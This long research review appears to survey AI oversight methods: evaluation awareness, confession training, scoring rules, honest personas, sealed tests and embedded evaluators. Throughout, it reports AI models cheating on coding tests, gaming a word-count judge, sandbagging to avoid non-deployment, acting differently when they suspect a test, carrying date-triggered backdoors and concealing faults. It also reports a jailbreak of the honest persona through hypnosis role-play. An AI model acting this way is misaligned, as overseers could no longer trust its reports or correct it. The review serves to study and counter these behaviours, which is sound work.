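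### Building tests from real use

Invented scenarios often contain details that reveal they are tests. Hobbhahn says that building a test now includes persuading the model that it isn't being tested, and that accurate details can make this harder. One test involved a successor to a model in OpenAI's o4-mini series. The tested model was so sure that the next model would be called GPT-5 that it did not believe the scenario, and Apollo had to change the set-up to fit the model's false belief.

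A developer can avoid inventing scenarios by reusing real requests. Anthropic reran a random sample of 9,000 requests that its staff had made to its coding tool, using Claude Opus 4.6, and found no sabotage. If it missed none, the true rate on such requests is probably below about one in 3,000. But most real requests give a model little reason to lie or sabotage anything, so this result is weak evidence of how a model behaves in the rare situations where it has one.

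Old conversations also carry traces of the model that took part in them. One method removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues regenerated up to nine messages this way, but the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. That share did not steadily decline as they replaced more messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models. Before a new model's release, the developer has to use conversations from its predecessors.

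Real use can also look like a test. Opus 4.6 considered whether it was being tested when it found an empty database and when a user asked it to prove a false theorem, both of which can happen in ordinary work. This confusion could help an overseer, because a model that often mistakes real work for a test has more reason to behave the same way in both.

### Limiting how far behaviour can differ

Another approach is to reduce the information that a model can use to tell tests from real work. Researchers showed in 2026 that a model's behaviour can differ between tests and deployment only up to a limit, which depends on how much information about the setting is in the internal representations that feed into its decisions.

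A simple case shows why. Suppose tests and real tasks are equally common, and the best possible classifier reading those representations identifies the setting correctly with probability A. The rate of any behaviour, such as lying, can then differ between the two settings by at most

2A − 1

If the classifier can only guess, A is 0.5 and the rates must be equal. At 60% accuracy, they can differ by up to 20 percentage points, so a model that lied in 5% of tests could lie in up to 25% of real tasks. At 80% accuracy, the limit is 60 points, which is too loose to be much use.

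The limit depends on the best possible classifier, but an overseer has only the ones it has built. If those fail, the information may still be there, as it was in Donnelly and colleagues' model, so the real limit could be much higher than the overseer calculates.

The same researchers trained several open models to carry less information about the setting. This reduced the failures they had planted, such as flattering users about science or switching to bad behaviour after a certain date, without measurably harming the models' other work. The results varied between models. Flattery dropped suddenly at a moderate training strength. In some of the date-triggered cases, the bad behaviour subsided even though the models still carried readable information about the setting, and stronger training sometimes made the results fluctuate. The researchers concluded that the method makes such behaviour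 harder but can't guarantee its removal.

This kind of training also uses a detector of test awareness as a target, so it could weaken the overseer's other ways of measuring awareness, much as the Aether runs weakened held-out monitors. Hobbhahn worries that every remedy might make awareness less visible without reducing it. A developer that tries a remedy should keep a separate measure out of training, such as peralice's comparison of the same task with and without a line saying it is a test.

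## Rewarding honest self-reports separately

Overseers use tests and detectors to establish what an agent did without relying on its word, though the agent often already knows. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on coding tasks. In 97% of them, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification it was supposed to follow. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, told the user at least part of this in 61% of its cheating episodes but explained the conflict clearly in only 18%. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, agents identified the shortcut and presented it as a success in 43% of 681 reward-hacking runs.

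An agent has good reason to hide a fault if admitting it means losing the reward. The overseer can remove that reason by letting the agent keep whatever it earned on the task, even if it admits a fault, and giving it a second reward based only on whether its account of the task is true. The agent then risks losing the second reward if it gives a false account. However, an agent that cheats and admits it also keeps what it gained by cheating.

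### Scoring rules

A report is often a matter of degree, such as how confident an agent is that its work is correct. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives an agent its highest average score when it reports what it really expects. One example, from Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, is

2sx − x²

where x is the report and s is the result, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a student can expect to get 70% of an exam right. If she reports 0.7, her average score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.7² = 0.49. If she reports 0.9 or 0.5, it is 0.45. In general, an agent with a true expectation of t averages t² − (x − t)², so it loses the square of its exaggeration or false modesty.

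The rule also works for a yes-or-no result. A model that thinks its code has a 30% chance of working scores 0.09 on average if it reports 30%. If it claims to be certain the code works, it scores 1 when the code works and −1 when it doesn't, an average of −0.4.

A scoring rule compares the report with a result, which can be hard to obtain. Meir and colleagues imagine a home exam on which students report their own grades and can cheat freely. The examiner can make some of them retake the exam under supervision. Each student wants the highest possible grade, and the examiner must never give an honest student less than she deserves.

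If a retake always reveals the truth, the examiner can use a cutoff. If the cutoff is 60, anyone who reports 60 or less gets 60 without a check. The examiner checks a quarter of the students who report 80 and gives zero to any caught lying. A student who falsely reports 80 can therefore expect 0.75 × 80 = 60, the same grade she would get by reporting 60. For the same reason, a report of 100 needs a 40% chance of a check. Meir and colleagues prove that no other scheme meeting their conditions can both need fewer checks and inflate grades less. With the spread of scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, checking 20% of students would keep the average inflation below 5% of the grade.

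This scheme would punish an honest student who has a bad day at the retake. Meir and colleagues' last mechanism allows for such noise and checks nobody if everyone behaves as the theory predicts. It requires the examiner to know exactly how many students deserve each grade, but not which students.

Suppose three students deserve 90, four deserve 70 and three deserve 50. The examiner finds the highest grade claimed by more students than deserve it, makes everyone who claimed it retake the exam, and grades them by a scoring rule that gives an honest student almost exactly what she deserves on average. Everyone else gets the grade they claimed, and all ten get a small bonus, say 5 points. If a student who deserves 50 claims 70, five students have claimed 70 instead of four, so all five retake the exam. Before the bonus, the liar averages about 49 points instead of the 50 she would have got by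 telling the truth. The four honest students average 69.5, and the bonus more than makes up for the half point they lose.

If a student who deserves 70 claimed only 50, the other student could overclaim and the totals would still be right. But she would do better to claim her 70, even if that led to a retake. So honest reporting is the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of reports in which no student can gain by changing just their own.

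The mechanism's weakness is that it relies on an exact count. If the examiner wrongly believes that four students deserve 90, one student can falsely claim a 90 without risk. Meir and colleagues call this a toy mechanism and think an overseer is unlikely to have such precise information. A developer that wants its model to admit to cheating has the same problem, because the developer is usually trying to find out how many tasks the model cheated on.

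### How confessions work

OpenAI applied the idea of a separate reward to a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method. After the model has answered a user, a system message asks it for a report, called a confession, with three parts:

- a list of all the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
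- an analysis of whether it followed each one
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

A second model, the judge, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect the reward and keep what he gained.

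The judge doesn't have ground-truth labels that establish whether the answer broke an instruction. A developer with such labels could penalise the violation directly and would hardly need a confession. Because the judge works without them, the developer can also ask for confessions throughout normal training, instead of only in specially built traps. Barak and colleagues hope this will prevent the model from learning to confess only where it recognises a safety test.

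OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, made-up facts and other misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess 4.4% of the time, which appears to be a share of all answers. If the model had misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its misbehaviour.

### Why admitting may be easier than denying

A model that has learned to fool the judge of its answers might also learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues accept that both judges can be fooled, but argue that honesty is the easier way to earn the confession reward. If an honest attempt at a hard coding problem has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, training will favour the trick. Suppose a false denial also has a 50% chance of fooling the confession judge. Admitting the trick still earns more if the judge accepts true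 admissions more than half the time. It probably will, because a model that rigged a test can show exactly how it did so, and the judge only has to verify that account. To reject a false denial, the judge has to find the fault itself.

OpenAI tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with a prescribed number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put a number such as "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. As it used this trick more often, the judge became worse at recognising answers that broke the rule. The same weak judge also assessed the confessions, yet the model came to confess to nearly 100% of the rules it broke.

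This kind of fault is easy to confess, because a judge that can't reliably count a whole letter can still check the one sentence that the confession points to. Other faults are hard to explain. In an online discussion of the method, one critic imagined a model that has subtly tampered with its own evaluation. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering on its own, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest account of it and marking that account as wrong. The model then does better by confessing to a few trivial faults and leaving out the tampering. To make confessing the tampering the better choice, the penalty for a discovered omission would have to be more than 50 times the loss from a misunderstood admission. The researchers replied that they were adding a heavy penalty for such omissions and exploring judges with more computing power than the model they judge.

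Confession training may also have made the model less likely to admit properly to sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. In OpenAI's test for sandbagging, the model reads that OpenAI will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. Barak and colleagues read the confessions and found that most of the apparent failures were borderline. In these, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to stay below the limit.

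Another researcher objected that this missing reason matters most. Experiments that changed the prompt had shown that at least one OpenAI model, o3, does underperform because of the threat to its deployment. OpenAI's researchers agreed that confessions currently reveal a model's actions better than its reasons, and that the result needs more study. The objection is serious because a developer that looked only at the average across tests would see only that confessions were improving.

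### More honest or more thorough?

Sam Marks, whose group at Anthropic had tested similar training, doubted that OpenAI's training had made the model more honest. His group's study, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists under November 2025, compared ways of getting the truth out of various dishonest models. Training on honest self-reports raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings that differed from the training material. In three of the settings, the researchers had trained the models to lie about particular facts, and honesty training on unrelated examples made them lie less about those facts. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* describes this kind of further training as the study's most effective way to increase honesty.

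Marks argues that such training helps only in situations where the model would otherwise have lied. His main evidence comes from *Spilling the Beans*, in which Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answers a school-level question and then says truthfully whether its answer was right. Half of the answers are wrong. They then gave the original and trained models long tasks with an aim the models were told to keep secret, such as booking flights only with American Airlines. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret aim, while the trained model nearly always admitted it and almost never claimed one when it had none. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

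The result depended on the model giving the wrong answers itself, as it learned to do in the main experiment. When Li and colleagues instead put the wrong answers into the conversation and trained the model only to admit them, it admitted secret aims much less often on two of the four tasks, and questioning it revealed no details on any task. GPT-4.1 could already identify planted errors almost perfectly, so this training had no dishonesty to correct.

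They also tried questions so hard that the model confidently believed a wrong answer. Training the model to call that answer false, which was correct but contradicted its belief, mostly removed the effect. Training it to call the answer true largely restored the effect. An overseer that rewards self-reports for matching the facts may therefore teach little honesty on questions the model gets wrong.

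The model received its secret aims in written instructions that also told it not to reveal them, so confessing meant disobeying. In a separate test, the trained model followed such instructions 61% of the time when a user's request conflicted with them, down from 72% before training. Li and colleagues think this drop probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause. The training did nothing to stop the model from pursuing the secret aims.

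OpenAI's confession training started from a model that already confessed well. Its researchers had found no intentional omissions in the trained model's confessions, and they found none in the original model's when they checked its failures after Marks asked about them. Marks concluded that training had probably made the confessions more thorough and competent. The researchers thought this might be right but did not rule out that training had made the model more honest. They pointed out that the judge in their tests used different instructions from the one in training, so the model was probably not just learning what one judge scored highly. But the training judge seemed to favor longer confessions, and on some tests the trained model also confessed slightly more often to faults it did not have, which could happen if training had made it more talkative.

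The word-count experiment could help settle the matter, because the model did learn to deceive a judge, but OpenAI ran it only with confession training. Its researchers expected that without that training, confessions would have stayed about as accurate as they were at the start. Marks expected that they might even have improved, since in his unpublished experiments, models that learned to cheat had not become more likely to hide it when asked. He would be more convinced by a test in which a model not trained to confess lies in its confessions.

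An overseer that only wants to learn about faults also benefits from greater thoroughness. The difference between thoroughness and honesty matters when a model has something to hide, because a thorough model may still leave that out.

### A separate channel for honesty

Confessions might also work by giving the model a place to write where dishonesty has never been rewarded. A model's chain of thought seems to work somewhat like this, since models often write there that they are about to cheat and then hide it in the answer. Marks's group tried to create such a place with a marked block of text. They trained the model to write in an unusual style inside the block, and also to lie in its ordinary answers but tell the truth about the same questions in the block. None of this worked better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to use the block. Lies the model had learned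 to tell in its answers also appeared in the block.

Asking for a separate report without special training may achieve even less. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes a case in which a model filled in a structured self-report while writing its answer, and the report mirrored the answer.

More recent work has had better results by separating the two roles further. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, put an "honest persona" into a small set of extra weights, switched on only after the main model has answered so that it can't affect the answer. They tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward, such as a preference for mentioning countries' populations, and never to admit this. The honest persona identified 96.6% of the answers that exploited a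 quirk and cleared 95.3% of those that did not. An ordinary copy of Llama reading the same answers caught only 46.1% of the exploits, so the persona was probably using knowledge that the answers did not reveal. A version of the persona trained without any examples of reward hacking did equally well.

To keep the persona from merely imitating what an outsider would say, Dietz and colleagues let the model that wrote its training reviews see which hidden instructions had produced each answer. The persona was still very bad at recognising made-up statistics unless they trained it on that problem, perhaps because the main model doesn't always register that it is inventing a number. An automated attacker also jailbroke the persona in two smaller models, in about four attempts on average, usually with a role-play about hypnosis. Adding the sentence "I note I am being jailbroken" to the request stopped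 the attack on one of these models but made no difference to the other.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) goes further towards scoring reports against facts. It gives Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, a third role besides user and assistant. This "observer" answers questions about what the assistant did or would do, and the researchers check its answers against samples of the assistant's real behaviour. In one stage of training, the observer states a probability and its reward depends on the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the true one. An observer that said 80% when the truth was 60% would lose 0.04, the same as under the student's scoring rule.

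They then tested how well different methods distinguished misbehaviour, such as flattery, lies and reward hacking, from good behaviour in five new evaluations:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Separate observer | 0.907 |
| Same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

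The comparison between the first two rows is the best evidence so far that a separate channel helps, though the gain is small and comes from one model. The observer did best when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, training with Brier scores raised its AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as a much larger outside model's. Two other models trained on the same questions about Qwen scored below 0.7, which suggests that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights.

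Training the observer also changed the assistant, so the two roles were not fully separate. Questioning the new assistant directly gave an AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776. This change helped, but dishonesty that the assistant learns later could spread to the observer in the same way.

### What a silent overseer gains

An overseer can ask for a confession without revealing what it already knows if it makes the same request every time and returns only a score. If it has secret evidence about some tasks, it can score the agent's reports against that evidence. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) similarly checks reports against a tamper-proof record of the tests run on an agent's code. A small model failed all three attempts at one task but reported failure in two, and the record confirmed both reports. A reward for honesty can then credit a true report of failure even when the task reward is zero.

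Such scores still leak information, as they do when a developer trains with a hidden lie detector. If an agent earns the confession reward whenever it admits the faults the overseer can see, it may learn to admit only those. Using a confession against the agent also defeats the purpose of a separate reward. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises developers not to train the assistant on what the observer reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

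The judge can also disbelieve an honest report. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gave language models a simple game in which a scorekeeper might be lying, along with one verified result that showed whether it was. The largest model recognised every lying scorekeeper, but called an honest one a liar 38% of the time even when nothing suspicious had happened. These were older models that had to answer without reasoning first, so current judges may do much better. But if a confession judge behaved this way, an agent that had done nothing wrong would lose the reward 38% of the time for saying so. It would get more reward on average by inventing a fault if the judge believed invented faults more than 62% of the time.

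Some models invent faults even without such an incentive. In *Did you lie?*, Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four untrained traits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) trained add-ons that make a model describe its own hidden habits. The add-ons succeeded 66% of the time on average, compared with 39% for a rival method. The rival method often invented habits when tested on a model with none planted. An overseer that keeps its evidence secret should be especially careful about false confessions, because an agent that can't see the evidence is poorly placed to correct them.

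Confessions also depend on the question. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested models with 14 different planted quirks and found that confession rates varied greatly between three versions of the question. Li and colleagues got the most from their model by starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking more open ones. When they began with an open question about its secret aim, it more often denied having one or refused to answer. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may confess honestly to what the developer asks about but never mention a problem the developer did not think of. They therefore see chain-of-thought monitoring as a useful complement, since things no question covered may appear in the model's reasoning.

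## Proving that a secret check was fair

An overseer that hides its evidence can also hide its own failings. An agent that receives only a "fail" cannot tell whether the test was sound, careless, or rigged by the overseer to save money. An overseer that destroys value after every "fail" no longer profits from inventing one, but it can still be careless.

### Secrecy as cover

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat the overseer as an agent too, working for the public but possibly serving its own interests instead. They argue that regulators and courts should scrutinize the two usual excuses for secrecy, that disclosure would let people game the system and that it would reveal trade secrets. New York City's school officials, for example, use both to justify not telling parents how the admissions lottery works.

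By their account, disclosing a detail of a test can seriously increase gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The test relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the overseer cares about.
- The detail concerns something the agent can change.
- The change is cheap enough to be worthwhile.
- The change improves the agent's result without making it more deserving.

Reused exam questions largely meet all four conditions, because a student can memorise an answer without understanding it. A person's age in a credit formula fails the second. Trade secrecy has its own condition, that the developer needs secrecy to recover its costs. A company usually doesn't need it if a public agency has already paid it to build a custom system.

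Cofone and Strandburg would make overseers publish at least their error rates for each social group, meaning how often they fail people who deserve to pass and pass people who deserve to fail. Publishing these rates doesn't reveal the test questions, and it can help others judge whether an overseer really needs secrecy to prevent gaming. Suppose a test wrongly passes 200 of 500 dishonest applicants and wrongly fails only 5 of 500 honest ones. Gaming would increase the wrongful passes, but this overseer already tolerates many of them, so there is reason to doubt that it keeps the test secret to prevent gaming.

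They accept that some disclosures spoil a test. A very accurate test is usually hard to game, and a very bad one is hardly worth protecting, but the best available test is sometimes one of middling accuracy that agents could game if it were disclosed. Tests of AI models probably fall into this middle group more often than tests of loan applicants do. An applicant has to spend money or effort to change her circumstances, whereas training against a published lie detector could easily produce a model that evades it.

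That is a good reason to hide the detector but not its error rates. Cofone and Strandburg argue that an overseer which cannot even estimate those rates has failed a minimum standard. Estimating them is hard because the overseer rarely learns who was really lying, but a rough estimate is often possible. For example, researchers checked 150 of the MASK lie test's automatic verdicts by hand.

### Sealing a test in advance

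An overseer can prove that it did not change a test after seeing the answers, using a hash function. This is a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common one, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A good hash function makes it impractical to find two files with the same fingerprint, or to work back from a fingerprint to the file except by guessing. An examiner could use it as follows:

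1. Before the exam, the examiner puts the questions, answer key and pass mark in a file and adds a long random string.
2. The examiner publishes the file's fingerprint in a dated public record.
3. Candidates take the exam and learn only whether they passed.
4. When the examiner retires the questions, it publishes the whole file, including the random string.
5. Anyone can compute the file's fingerprint and compare it with the one in the record. If they match, the examiner used no later version of the key or pass mark.

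The random string prevents candidates from confirming guesses. If the examiner sealed only a pass mark between 0 and 100, a candidate could compute all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes how to prove facts about a secret language model, guards against the same attack. A row of the model's rounded weights covers a small range of values, so without a random component, an auditor who suspected a particular row could confirm it.

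If the examiner seals each question separately, each with its own random string, it can open one disputed question and keep the rest secret. Sealing can also show that an overseer did not single anyone out for inspection. Suppose a regulator expects 100 reports, numbered 0 to 99, and seals the number 37. Once the reports are in, the firms publicly announce their own number, say 85. The sum is 122, so the regulator uses the last two digits and audits report 22. The regulator could not steer the choice because it had already fixed its number, and the firms could not because they did not know that number. The regulator opens the seal after the audit, and if it refuses, the firms should assume that it cheated.

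A seal proves that the test existed in a certain form on a certain date. It doesn't prove that the examiner marked the papers correctly, although candidates who kept copies of their answers can check this once the key is public. An examiner could also seal 20 different tests and open the most convenient one, unless the public record states which exam each fingerprint belongs to. An overseer can't open the seal if the evidence has to stay secret permanently, as an informant's name might.

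### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. Suppose Anna, who cannot distinguish red from green, holds a red ball and a green ball. Ben wants to convince her that the colours differ without telling her which is which. Anna puts the balls behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks Ben whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, Ben could only guess, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. If he is right every time, Anna can be confident that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

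*ZKBoost* (2026) applies such proofs to training a simpler kind of model and lists three requirements: an honest prover can always produce a valid proof, a prover without the right secret cannot, and the proof reveals nothing else about the secret. The prover seals the secret first, so it can't switch to another one halfway through.

An examiner could seal an answer key and then prove that a candidate's answers score 54% under it, below the published pass mark of 60%. The candidate would know that the examiner had applied the sealed key correctly, but not which answers were wrong. In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer holds the secret instead. The auditor sends random challenges, much as Anna does, and learns one agreed value but not the model's weights, activations or training data.

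A proof doesn't stop the result itself from leaking information. A candidate who could submit thousands of sets of answers could still reconstruct the answer key from the scores.

Zero-knowledge proofs have also so far done little to help an evaluator keep questions secret from a developer. Bucknall and colleagues note that both auditing schemes they review let the developer see the whole audit. The evaluator needs a guarantee that nobody logged the questions when they reached the developer's servers, and Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that provides one. This is harder to prove than a score, because the developer could prove it ran the right calculation and still have saved a copy of the questions.

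### Secure hardware

A secure enclave addresses the copying problem. It is a protected part of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read the data inside. The evaluator's questions and the developer's model would go into the enclave, and only the score would come out. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program it ran. Both sides still have to trust the chip's maker and check that the program does nothing else. An early demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe could run only fixed benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

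The evaluator also needs to know that the developer sells the same model it submitted for testing. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works, and think cryptography may eventually guarantee that the two versions match. But Volkswagen would have passed this check, since the cars it sold contained the same software as the cars it sent for testing.

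None of these techniques shows that a test measures honesty. An overseer could seal a lie detector that flags every answer, then prove in zero knowledge, or with a secure chip, that it had applied the detector exactly as promised.

### Public design with private content

Outside experts should judge whether a test measures what it is meant to, and they need something to examine. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and making its design public. The content includes the questions, the answers and the scoring formula. The design is a statement of what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does.

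The SAT's questions are secret, but its owner publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The equivalent for a lie test would be a study of whether models with better scores lie less to real users. NIST similarly tests face recognition software on secret images and publishes error analyses, including differences between demographic groups.

Scale AI ranks AI models using secret questions, but it also supplies clients with training data that may resemble those questions. Chatbot Arena publishes its ranking formula, which gives developers a fixed target, so Truong and colleagues include such formulas in the content to be hidden. They also consider AI tests harder to protect than the SAT, because a human candidate remembers only some of the questions, while a developer can log them all.

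It is hard to separate a test's design from its content, because a description precise enough for experts to criticise also reveals to a developer which kinds of task it can neglect. Critics who want everything published argue that any hidden part favours insiders, and that test-makers should deal with leaks by constantly adding new material. Truong and colleagues base their recommendation on economic theory and five case studies, which illustrate the trade-off but do not establish that a mixed design produces more trust or less gaming.

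### Evaluators who see the evidence

An overseer can also show its evidence to someone both sides trust. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each party only what that party needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers have to give up some control.

AI developers began a version of this in autumn 2026, in which they are the ones being examined and the public cannot see the evidence. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire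 would work inside the company.

The first large METR report under such terms shows both the value and the weakness of the arrangement. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. An outsider without access to confidential material would have had much less basis for that disagreement.

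However, the public could not check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, was less heavily redacted. It states that the developers withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it notes.

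The right to disclose the effect of redactions is very important in these agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the Apollo terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

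| Evaluator | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | That redactions were made, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
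| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; also staff conversations that OpenAI will not formally confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something |

An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it. Transluce accepts no payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests for more access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer.

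A trusted evaluator is useful only to the extent that it is independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR disclosed the social ties. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR lacks the protection of a government bank supervisor, which the bank can't dismiss. Apollo Research (2026) likewise warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

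### Appeals on confidential evidence

Evaluators judge a system as a whole, but a wrongly accused agent wants someone to reconsider its own case. Cofone and Strandburg suggest an oversight body or ombudsman for tests that the overseer can't safely disclose and compare it to a magistrate who reviews police evidence before issuing a warrant.

Whoever hears the appeal has the evidence but not the agent's side of the story. Some British courts appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret material and argues on behalf of the person it concerns. After seeing the material, the advocate can generally no longer discuss the case freely with that person, and so may never hear an innocent explanation the person could have given. The overseer can reduce this problem by giving the agent a summary, such as "your March invoices did not match a supplier's records", if the summary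 doesn't identify the source.

An overseer can also let a third party recheck a random sample of its verdicts, including those that nobody appealed. If a tenth of the verdicts were wrong, a reviewer who could recognise any mistake would have only a 0.5% chance of finding none in a sample of 50. Rechecking reveals no evidence to the agents and gives the public an error rate to judge the overseer by.

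### Whether an AI model can believe a promise

A developer might promise a model not to penalise it for admitting a fault, or to give it something it wants in return. A human employee could ask for a contract and sue if the employer broke it, but a model has no such right, and it usually learns about the offer only through the developer. The model could check that a file matches a fingerprint, but not that the developer had published the fingerprint a month earlier, because the developer could have invented the web page that shows it.

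Developers also give models reasons for doubt by testing them with invented situations. Baek and colleagues found that models may suspect a test even after being told that their users are real. Suppose a model loses 2 units of value by admitting something and receives 5 if the offer is genuine. Admitting is worthwhile only if the model believes the offer is at least 40% likely to be genuine. If the developer makes nine fake offers for every real one and the model can't tell them apart, the model should put the chance at 10%. The reward would then have to be at least 20, and an unusually generous offer may look even more like a test.

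A developer could try to make some of its statements to a model believable by reserving a special marker for true statements and never using it in a test. It would have to stop users from imitating the marker, and keep its promises publicly long enough that later models learn about its record in training. It could also sign a contract with a human third party, who would hold the promised payment and could sue on the model's behalf. An embedded evaluator could confirm that the developer had followed its own policy.

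The case for doing this is that a model may be the only source of information about what it is hiding, and a false promise can discredit every later offer once models learn of it. However, the developer can no longer use the marker to test how a model responds to an offer, and the model may treat every message without the marker as a likely test. A dishonest model could invent faults to collect the payment, so the developer would still have to verify each admission. It is also unclear whether current models want anything a developer could offer as payment.

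Ordinary training by reward changes a model's behaviour whether or not the model believes any promise. Promises matter mainly for a model that weighs the consequences of admitting something. A developer that isn't ready to make promises can at least avoid false ones, for example by telling the model that some of its tasks are tests and that it won't be told which.
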